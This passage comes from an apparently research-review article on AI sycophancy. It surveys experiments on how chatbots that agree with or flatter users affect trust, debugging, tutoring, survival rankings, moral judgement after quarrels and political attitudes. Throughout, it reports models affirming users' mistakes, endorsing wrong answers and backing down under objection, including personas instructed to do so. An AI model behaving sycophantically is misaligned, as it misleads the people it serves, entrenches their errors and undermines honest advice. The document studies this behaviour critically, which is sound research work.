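Bhalla and Gligorić also used the prompt, with the same debate examples, for moral judgements about Reddit posts and for choosing the better of two answers. Sycophancy fell in most models on these tasks, although Gemma became more sycophantic in one condition. The researchers also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence for or against a claim, and it did. They didn't test this in the other models, including Haiku, where over-correction was the greater concern.

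Imagining the opposite suggestion may not have produced the improvement. The models wrote out several steps of reasoning with the new prompt but could give only a one-word answer without it, so other kinds of reasoning might have helped as much. The new prompt also told them not to be sycophantic.

All the questions called for a single short choice, and no user objected to the answer. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the lack of objections matters, because deferring to a remark in the question and giving in to an objection seem to arise at different stages of training. A prompt that reduces deference to such remarks may do little to stop a model from giving in to objections.

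## Experiments on whether agreement wins or loses trust

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a shared task. The computer gave them sincere praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance, or plain feedback. Compared with people who received plain feedback, those who received the empty praise felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the computer more highly. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

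Fogg and Nass measured mood and liking, not trust, and someone can enjoy a computer's compliments without trusting its answers. Later experiments measured trust directly, with conflicting results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), trust ratings were 6–9% higher for a sycophantic chatbot, but an earlier experiment with factual questions had found the opposite.

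### A chatbot that agrees with every answer

In that earlier experiment, reported in *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, people wrote down a first answer and later gave a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and the other half used a version instructed to affirm and praise whatever the user said and never to correct it. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

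Carro measured behavioural trust by whether people consulted the chatbot and followed its answer. 47 of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT did so on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Carro measured self-reported trust by having participants rate eight statements about language models before and after the task. Self-reported trust rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic group, though by no more than one point out of five on any statement.

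The fall in stated trust was statistically significant among people who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Carro nevertheless concludes that sycophancy reduced trust whether or not people could check the answers, and participants' comments partly support this. Sixteen people who never saw the correct answers consulted and followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout. Fifteen of them said afterwards that it was neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve gave its tendency to agree with them as the reason.

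The comments suggest that people can recognise blatant agreement without an answer key. They also show a problem with the behavioural measure, which counted all 16 as trusting a chatbot that nearly all of them distrusted. If a chatbot endorses whatever the user thinks, following its advice and ignoring it lead to the same answer. The people who stopped consulting it may have found it useless.

The instructions also produced much cruder agreement than most people would get from an ordinary chatbot, and Carro acknowledges that the loss of trust could come from the tone or the content. Carro excluded 70 participants (41%) because they had not followed the instructions or the sycophantic chatbot had put accuracy first. Only the sycophantic group could lose people for the second reason, so the exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. Many people in the sycophantic group also seem to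 have blamed the customised chatbot. When asked about using language models again, 38% said they would under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT.

### Agreement with and without compliments

To separate agreement from praise, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o agent for about six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinions in a preliminary survey were fairly evenly divided.

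Every agent began with arguments on both sides. Once the person had stated a view, an adaptive agent gave only arguments that supported it, while a consistent agent continued to present both sides. Half of the participants in each condition had an agent that also paid compliments, such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half had one with a neutral, professional tone. Afterwards, people rated how authentic the agent seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

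| Tone | Adapts to the user's view | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary agent seem less authentic but made the neutral agent seem more authentic. In their comments, 26 people who had talked to the complimentary, adaptive agent were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who had talked to the neutral, adaptive agent thought it agreed with him because he was "making good points".

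The evidence about trust is less direct and comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Adapting to the user's view changed how authentic the agent seemed, and perceived authenticity was associated with trust. Through perceived authenticity, adaptation's effect on trust in the agent's competence was 0.16 points lower when the agent complimented the user.

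Agreement and compliments also increased trust in other ways. Agreement reduced reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when they think they are being pushed towards a view, and this was associated with a gain of about 0.25 points in trust in the agent's competence. Compliments made the agent seem more like a social being, which was also associated with higher trust. Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary agents lose trust when they adapt, but their estimates support this only for the part of the effect that passes through authenticity. The estimates come from separate analyses, so their sum is not the overall effect.

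Participants also perceived little difference in tone. They rated the complimentary agents 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun argues in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) that changes of opinion are harder to detect when the agent keeps a neutral tone. This could explain the pattern, but the experiment's published results do not show whether compliments made the changes easier to notice.

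If Sun is right, the agreement that people find most convincing may also entrench their opinions the most. Among people who already leaned one way, 72.9% of those who talked to the neutral, adaptive agent kept or strengthened their view, compared with 57.1% of those who talked to the neutral agent that presented both sides. The comparison was exploratory, and attitudes did not change significantly overall.

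### A more accurate agent with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an agent that agreed less than usual as well as agents that agreed more. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three different system prompts and left a fourth version, the baseline, without one. Before any participants talked to these four personas, the researchers put them through scripted tests:

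| Persona | Main instruction | Accepted the user's framing | Excused both sides of a quarrel | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Put accuracy first; change position only for a good reason | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | None | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | Affirm the user first; raise concerns gently | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | Agree, and back down if the user objects | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

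The last column shows how often each persona's final answer was correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. On a separate set of questions without pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 54.3%. The prompts therefore barely changed what the model could answer but greatly changed how well it held on to an answer.

In the first study with people, 200 participants each discussed stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one persona. They then rated the conversation on five-point scales. Adjusted for topic and participants' initial opinions, the objective persona's ratings were 0.78 points below the baseline's for respecting the participant's view, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. Its ratings for respect and satisfaction were also lower than those of both sycophantic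 personas. People still generally trusted the objective persona, giving it an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline.

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. This may be because the baseline was already quite sycophantic, as the scripted tests had shown, so further agreement added little.

People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall difference among the four personas was borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Losing some confidence about a debatable policy may be reasonable, but people may still find it unpleasant and rate the agent lower for it.

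In the second study, another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, received at least two rounds of feedback from one persona, and made the changes themselves. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, though only the difference from the soft-sycophantic persona was statistically significant. A language model graded the emails with no indication of which persona had given the feedback. Scores improved by about 0.3 points out of 5 on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their English as advanced.

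Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between accuracy and ratings an accuracy–approval gap, but the accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks. The participants discussed policies, which have no answer key, so they could not see the objective persona keep a correct answer or the hard-sycophantic one abandon it. The researchers measured trust only in the opinion study, with a single statement about the agent's information and reasoning. The results therefore do not show that people would trust an accurate agent less if they could see how accurate it was.

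Tone may also explain some of the gap. The objective prompt asked for respect, but also for brevity and no unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic prompts asked for warmth. People may have disliked the curtness more than the disagreement. Giving every persona the same instructions on tone, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did, could separate the two explanations.

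### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments made different comparisons. Carro compared an extremely agreeable chatbot with an ordinary one, while Naveed and Fain's clearest result concerns an agent that was less agreeable than usual. People could reasonably distrust a chatbot that endorses every guess and also give lower ratings to one that challenges their politics.

The effect of agreement on trust also depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot about Napoleon wants information they don't have, so hearing their own guess repeated doesn't help. Someone discussing the four-day week already has an opinion, and there is no correct answer to show that the agent was wrong to support it. But even when a question has a right answer, people may not notice that the agent has misled them. Bo (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, found that 71% of people working on a technical problem noticed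 no sycophancy, and that they rated a highly sycophantic chatbot just as reliable as a less sycophantic one. Agreement probably reduces trust most when people can see the mistake, or when the agent praises them so heavily that they become suspicious.

Some of the conflict comes from how researchers measure trust. The people who followed Carro's chatbot while calling it unreliable would count as trusting or distrusting depending on the measure. An uncomfortable conversation can also lower ratings of respect or satisfaction, even if the person believes what the agent told them.

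These chatbot experiments were also short. The experiments by Carro and by Naveed and Fain each took less than about half an hour, and Sun and Wang's took about ten minutes. They were too short to show what happens when, for example, a student enjoys a tutor's agreement for weeks and then discovers from a failed test that it was wrong. All the conversations were typed, and a voice might change how sincere agreement seems.

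### When people discover a mistake

Other experiments measure trust after an AI system makes a visible mistake. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Their trust fell after a mistake, whether it came early or late, and recovered quickly. Their reliance on the advice fell only after an early mistake, and also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional error.

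In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with a mistake in the third answer. Trust in the model dropped immediately and recovered much more slowly than ratings of how reliable each answer was. One group also saw confidence scores, another received an explanation of what the system could do, and a third had some control over the system and could give feedback. Trust recovered at the same rate in all three groups. Because every group received a remedy, the experiment cannot show whether any of them was better than none.

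The timing of an error may matter less when people decide how to use a system. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that timing had no significant effect once users had more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions. Students often have that kind of control over a tutor, since they can ask it for a hint, check its answer or ignore it.

These studies looked at systems that made occasional mistakes but otherwise performed well. A student's trust in a sycophantic tutor might recover after the tutor answered several neutral questions correctly, but the tutor would be just as likely to agree the next time the student stated a wrong idea.

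The source of a correction also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly agent called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when the expert chatbot did and 4.76 when the web page did.

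Sen and Lee found that Drew had more credibility after self-correction than after the other corrections. They conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but their study can't show this because it had no rating from before the mistake and no group in which Drew made no mistake.

The finding also suggests a risk that the experiment did not test. An agent that abandons a correct answer when the user objects may apologise and offer a "correction" that can look just like honest self-correction. Sen and Lee's participants saw self-correction as a sign of honesty, so a user who was wrong might trust the agent more for giving in.

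An analysis of students' ChatGPT logs, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), is consistent with this possibility. ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest predictor that students would keep using it, while wrong or contradictory answers predicted that they would use it less. But the apologies may not have caused students to stay, because a student who gives up after a mistake doesn't stay to point it out and receive an apology.

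### Trust in tutors that make mistakes

Researchers have found that people lose trust after visible errors in legal advice and trivia. Carro found a similar loss among people who saw the correct answers after using a chatbot that endorsed their guesses, and Naveed and Fain measured lower trust in an agent that challenged people's opinions. Two claims about tutors are inferences from these results: that students will lose trust in a tutor when they discover it agreed with their mistakes, and that honest disagreement will earn a tutor more trust in the long run.

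There is little direct evidence from education. In a course-planning experiment, *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people who received faulty advice trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use that advisor again. However, the advisor was a human expert working with an AI assistant, and students may judge a tutoring program differently, perhaps because they explain its mistakes differently. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, one student attributed an AI tutor's grading mistake to its limited memory, while another attributed a grading mistake to ordinary human fallibility. A student who blames a technical limit may expect the same mistake again, but two comments cannot establish a pattern, and the researchers call for systematic work on the question.

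Trust may also make users slower to discover a chatbot's errors. Li, Song and colleagues planted factual errors in the answers of a statistics tutoring chatbot, and most learners struggled to detect them (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). Learners who trusted the tutor less correctly reported its errors more often, according to a university account of the work (Stevens, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). This does not prove that distrust made them more careful, since people who already knew some statistics may have been both more sceptical and better at finding errors.

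Making a tutor sound less certain can reduce students' reliance on it without necessarily helping them learn. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a tutor that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't help students decide which ones to check.

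In *Charm-bots*, Molina, Lum and colleagues propose an experiment on how a chatbot's tone affects students' trust. Thirty-four students would ask ChatGPT about chemistry and vague medical symptoms, and it would answer half of them in a friendly tone and the rest in a neutral one. They expect the friendly tone to increase trust. With 17 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. The plan also does not include showing students that the chatbot has made a mistake.

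## Experiments on learning and problem-solving

A student who starts to distrust an agreeable tutor only after failing a test has already spent time learning something false. To measure this harm, researchers need to have people work with an agent on problems about which they already hold misconceptions, then test what they believe or can do. Few experiments have done this, and the most informative one had 24 participants.

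### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

Bo and colleagues recruited undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They averaged about three out of five on a screening quiz. The students had to fix two programs that trained models to predict people's incomes and the quality of wine, respectively. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. In the wine program, for instance, some measurements were on a much larger scale than others, which hampered the model's learning. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other.

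Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each message, one copy of the model, which had notes on the planted errors, listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. A second copy received the list and wrote the reply. In the agreeable version, the second copy had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, suggest solutions that fitted them, and never hint at a better answer. In the corrective version, it had no instructions about agreement, and receiving the list was enough to make it correct the misconceptions.

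Before chatting, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the code and rated 12 statements about it, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again.

The researchers scored each repaired program on data it had not seen, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds. On a scale from 0% (the broken program) to 100% (every planted error fixed), students' average improvement was 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one (p = 0.003). Results with the agreeable chatbot varied so much (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made their programs worse.

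The students' beliefs changed less. On statements they had been wrong about, their ratings moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot but did not move significantly with the agreeable one. Bo and colleagues describe the agreeable chatbot as reinforcing misconceptions, but the ratings don't show that the misconceptions grew stronger. The chatbots also made no significant difference to how many statements students got right, though they did affect how confidently students held correct beliefs.

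Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally often. With the agreeable chatbot, however, they spent significantly more of their time over-relying on it, following advice that was wrong or irrelevant. One student asked about a mistaken idea, received code that implemented it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The program scores do not depend on how the researchers defined over-reliance, but part of the difference in over-reliance does, because they counted a confirming reply as one sign of it and only the agreeable chatbot had instructions to confirm mistakes.

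Corrections did not always work either. Another student believed that a model with only six inputs could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern). The corrective chatbot explained that it could, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot less reliable because it had disagreed.

Of the 17 students who noticed no sycophancy, five noticed some other difference, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and twelve noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked poor questions. Even so, the students gave the corrective chatbot higher ratings for offering alternative ideas and for keeping them engaged, and they felt they had improved the program more with it. They rated the two about equally for helpfulness and enjoyment.

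The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary chatbot. The researchers encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, because open questions gave the agreeable chatbot little to agree with. The corrective chatbot also had indirect help from an answer key, which most chatbots lack. Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether an agreeable chatbot is worse than none.

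Naveed and Fain found no such harm when people revised emails with sycophantic feedback, perhaps because the harm depends on the user having a wrong idea for the chatbot to agree with. Their estimates are consistent with only small differences from the ordinary chatbot, of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People writing a complaint about headphones have few chances to be badly wrong, and they could improve their drafts without discovering a hidden cause.

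### How a wrong answer comes back

Bo and colleagues told one chatbot to agree, but Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave GPT-4o no such instruction in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots, aged 50 on average, ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. For each situation, they made a ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. The researchers compared the top six items with an expert ranking, which GPT-4o did not have.

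They scored each list with a standard measure that gives more weight to the top places:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the value of the item in place $i$, and $Z$ is the total for the experts' own list, so a perfect list scores 1.

A classic exercise of this kind, about a crew stranded on the moon, can show how an error spreads. The experts' top six items are, in order, oxygen, water, a star map, food, a radio and rope. Suppose oxygen is worth 6 points, water 5, and so on down to 1 for rope, and all other items are worth nothing.

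1. Working alone, a user lists oxygen, water, a magnetic compass, the star map, food and the radio. The compass is useless, because the moon has no global magnetic field, and the rope is missing. The list scores 0.94.
2. The user shows the chatbot this list and asks whether it looks sensible.
3. The chatbot returns the same list and adds that a compass will help the crew find their way.
4. The user now seems to have a second opinion in favour of the compass, and submits it in third place. Nobody has mentioned the rope.

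The missing rope matters as much as the compass. In the 2-4-6 experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people also needed an example that did not come from their own guess to find the rule.

In the real experiment, people's first lists contained an average of 2.2 wrong items out of six. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the chatbot's advice. People whose errors were repeated in the advice also ended with less accurate rankings. The estimated difference between advice that repeated every error and advice that repeated none was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

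These are associations, since the study did not assign people to receive echoed errors. The user and GPT-4o might have independently chosen the same plausible but wrong item, and the paper reports no rankings that GPT-4o made without seeing a user's ideas. Koyuturk and colleagues also found a strong link between repeated errors and poor advice, but this is partly true by definition, because a list containing wrong items scores lower. They suggest that some of the copying may come from language models' general tendency to repeat what is already in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to agree with the user.

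### What the training changed

Halfway through the experiment, everyone watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video then gave 28 people general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about AI agreement and their own biases, along with five techniques, such as leaving their assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

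The sycophancy training cut the odds that the chatbot repeated a wrong item in the same place by about three-quarters relative to the comparison group. But the share of users' wrong items that reappeared anywhere in the advice did not fall significantly more than in the comparison group, and final rankings did not improve more either. In the moon example, a trained user might get the compass back in sixth place instead of third. That would raise the score from 0.94 to 0.97, even though the list would still include the compass and omit the rope.

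According to the paper's abstract, the training significantly improved the chatbot's advice, but the reported results show less copying of positions, not a higher score for the advice. In the trained group, the users' and the chatbot's orderings of wrong items were also more similar at the start, so some of the later drop in similarity may be a return to normal. Both groups heard the warning about sycophancy, so the experiment cannot show what effect the warning had.

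### Asking the source they trust less

Students who learn to distrust a chatbot may keep using it, like the eight graduate students Pal and colleagues interviewed. These students compared explanations of electrical circuits written by people and by AI, first without labels and then with labels that were sometimes swapped. One valued teaching assistants' experience of where students struggle but did not want to bother them. Another knew that AI makes mistakes but liked checking its answers in private, and admitted using it "way more than I probably should".

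Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on access and the fear of being judged. They asked students what they preferred but did not record whom they consulted over a term, so trust and reliance may be less distinct in practice. Still, one of Bo's participants described the same habit, though with more trust in chatbots. This student no longer talked to teaching assistants or professors, expected a chatbot to correct any mistake, and came to rely too much on the agreeable one.

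For learning, losing the conversation with a teaching assistant may matter more than the level of trust, since the teaching assistant might have caught the error. Pal and colleagues suggest that when a student keeps asking about one concept, an AI system could help the student write a question for a teaching assistant. They have not tested this.

### Do weaker learners lose most?

Mishra argues in *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025) that the students who most need help are the least able to notice when a chatbot is wrong, and that AI therefore widens the gaps between learners. Arvin drew a similar conclusion from simulated students.

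A sycophantic tutor can leave weaker students with far more misconceptions than an honest tutor would, without widening the gap between them and stronger students. Suppose a weaker student has misconceptions about 40 topics out of 100 and a stronger student about 10. The tutor endorses half of each student's misconceptions and successfully corrects the rest. The weaker student catches one in ten of the bad endorsements, and the stronger student catches half. The weaker student is left with 18 misconceptions and the stronger with 2.5. The gap has shrunk from 30 to 15.5, but a tutor that corrected everything would have closed it. Mishra's stronger claim, that gaps grow, holds only if the tutor also creates new errors or helps stronger students in ways that weaker ones miss.

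The experiments have not settled whether agreeable chatbots do more harm to people who know less about a subject. Bo and colleagues adjusted for knowledge of machine learning but did not test whether it changed the size of the harm. They found that the agreeable chatbot harmed the beliefs of frequent chatbot users less, but frequent use reflects experience with chatbots, not knowledge of the subject. In the survival tasks, people with worse first rankings received worse advice, as the argument predicts. But a gap of 0.10 between two people's first rankings went with a gap of only about 0.04 between their final ones. Some of that narrowing is probably chance, since an unusually bad first attempt tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Still, the results do not support the idea that people who started out worse fell further behind.

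Choudhary, Dastgeer and colleagues (2026), in *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, surveyed 542 university students in Saudi Arabia. Students who saw their AI as more sycophantic also reported less planning and checking of their own work, which was associated with greater dependence on AI and, in turn, less independent study. The indirect association between perceived sycophancy and independent study through these steps is weak (0.38 × 0.45 × −0.30, or about −0.05 on a standardised scale). The survey did not test learning, and perceived sycophancy may be a poor measure of actual sycophancy if most students fail to notice it, as most did in Bo's study.

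### Trials of tutors, and the one that is missing

Recent trials show the value of working through mistakes. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, people saw the correct answer, read a general explanation, read an explanation that also addressed their own error, or talked to an AI tutor that asked guiding questions. The tutor led people to a correct equation after 64% of their errors. People who used the tutor then scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on harder versions of the practised problems than people who had read explanations (p = 0.048), but not on other problems. Their sessions took nearly twice as long.

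One of the conversations contrasts usefully with the compass. A participant had 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate in one side, and wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one side. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant gave it correctly. When the tutor reintroduced the gate, the participant went back to the original equation. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. An agreeable tutor would have accepted the first equation without asking the questions that led to the correction.

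In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a field experiment with more than 6,000 American middle-school students, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that AI help after a mistake made the next attempt more likely to be right. Gains on a test a week later were only marginally significant, and appeared when students also had to master one exercise before moving on. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 64.5% of students corrected their mistake after a fixed hint, compared with over 90% after interactive tutoring. But Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

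These trials compare AI tutoring with other kinds of help or with none. No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have assigned students to a sycophantic or a corrective tutor and then measured what they learned. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) compares response styles, but its students are simulated.

The missing trial would first test each student's misconceptions, then randomly assign students to tutors that use the same model and the same friendly tone but differ in whether they endorse mistakes. One tutor could always agree, to test whether harm is possible, while another could agree about as often as current models do, to estimate how much harm to expect. Kasneci and Kasneci, for example, recorded agreement in 14% of replies under pressure. Another group would practise without a tutor, to test whether an agreeable tutor is worse than none. The researchers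 would have to correct any false beliefs afterwards, and with children they might reasonably compare only an existing product and a more corrective version of it.

Students would take the final tests without the tutor, immediately and again some weeks later. Testing without the tutor matters because *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used an AI assistant did worse on the last problems, after it was removed. The tests should also cover what students got right at the start, in case the corrective tutor talked them out of some of it.

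If the two tutors' effects differed by 0.24 standard deviations, as in the fencing experiment, a study would need about 270 students per tutor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether weaker learners lose most would take about four times as many, or roughly 2,200 students in total, if the effects on the weaker and stronger halves of the class differed by the same amount.

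## Experiments on personal, moral and political advice

Experiments on advice measure what people think, intend or choose after talking to an agent, because questions such as whether someone owes their sister an apology have no answer key, unlike the questions about code used to test students. Researchers compare these participants with people who talked to a different agent or to none, and the results depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

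### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known of these experiments appear in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which the journal *Science* published in March 2026. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, approved of something the user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of messages:

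| Messages | Number | Chatbots approved | People approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

According to the paper's abstract, chatbots affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, the chatbots' approval rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, or more than twice as high. The paper doesn't explain how the 49 was calculated. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, but there is no human rate to compare with the 47. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the gap ranged from 38 points for a small Mistral model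 to 55 for one of Meta's Llama models.

The rates for advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For the typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so the 87% is based on roughly three replies in ten. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also counted the vaguer replies in several ways, and the chatbots still approved much more often than people did.

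The 51% is harder to interpret. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts whose writers Reddit had judged to be in the wrong. The chatbots had to give one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have excused the writer half the time. The figure shows that chatbots often disagree with Reddit's verdict, but it doesn't separate sycophancy from poor judgement as well as ELEPHANT's test of both sides of a quarrel does.

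### Affirmation after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not. They read either GPT-4o's affirming reply or a version rewritten to argue for the Reddit users' view. One experiment varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether people believed a person or an AI had written it.

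In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half had a version with instructions to treat their actions as justified, and half had a version with instructions to treat them as unjustified. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings of people who received affirmation differed from those of people who received disapproval:

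| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversations, people who received affirmation felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies higher, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it for similar questions.

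Affirmation changed people's judgement by about the same amount whether they believed the reply came from an AI or a human, although they trusted the supposed human adviser more. People also did not seem to see affirmation as bias. When they described the live chatbot in their own words, 7% of those who used the affirming version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the disapproving version.

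The affirming chatbot may have worked by keeping people's attention on themselves. Fewer than 10% of its messages raised the other person's point of view, while the disapproving chatbot raised it much more often. The researchers did not vary how often the chatbots did this separately from whether they affirmed the user, so they could not confirm this explanation. A further experiment could test it with an agent that affirms the user but also asks how the quarrel looked to the other person.

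### An artificial opponent

The affirming chatbot in the live experiment approved of users' actions about as often as commercial products do. The other chatbot was unrealistic, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and few people would choose an adviser like that. The experiment had no third group, so the difference between the two groups might have arisen because affirmation made people more sure of themselves, because condemnation made them less sure, or both.

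Cheng, Lee and colleagues looked for ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, and nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants had probably behaved well, so a chatbot that talked them into apologizing would have over-corrected, and lower willingness to repair would have been no harm. This objection applies less to the imagined quarrels, because strangers had blamed the writer and the disapproving reply gave their reasons.

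The researchers acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison and say that people often read neutral replies as approval. In a later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a team led by Lujain Ibrahim that included Cheng and Lee had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either an affirming or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the affirmed group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and was no worse at taking that person's perspective.

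This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because it concerns blame and perspective-taking rather than feeling in the right or wanting to apologise. But it makes it likely that part of the effect in *Science* came from the disapproving chatbot. The *Science* experiments are good evidence that people who have behaved badly form different intentions depending on whether an agent excuses or criticises them. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would be without it.

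### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a better comparison for this purpose in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about divisive political issues. The first experiment covered gun control and had four groups, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group talked to GPT-4o without special instructions, one to a version that validated their views, and one to a version that questioned them. The control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, people discussed abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5.

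Validation made people's attitudes slightly more extreme and certain, while disagreement made them slightly less so. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. It may not have been very sycophantic about gun control, and the result may not apply to subjects on which developers take less care to keep their models neutral.

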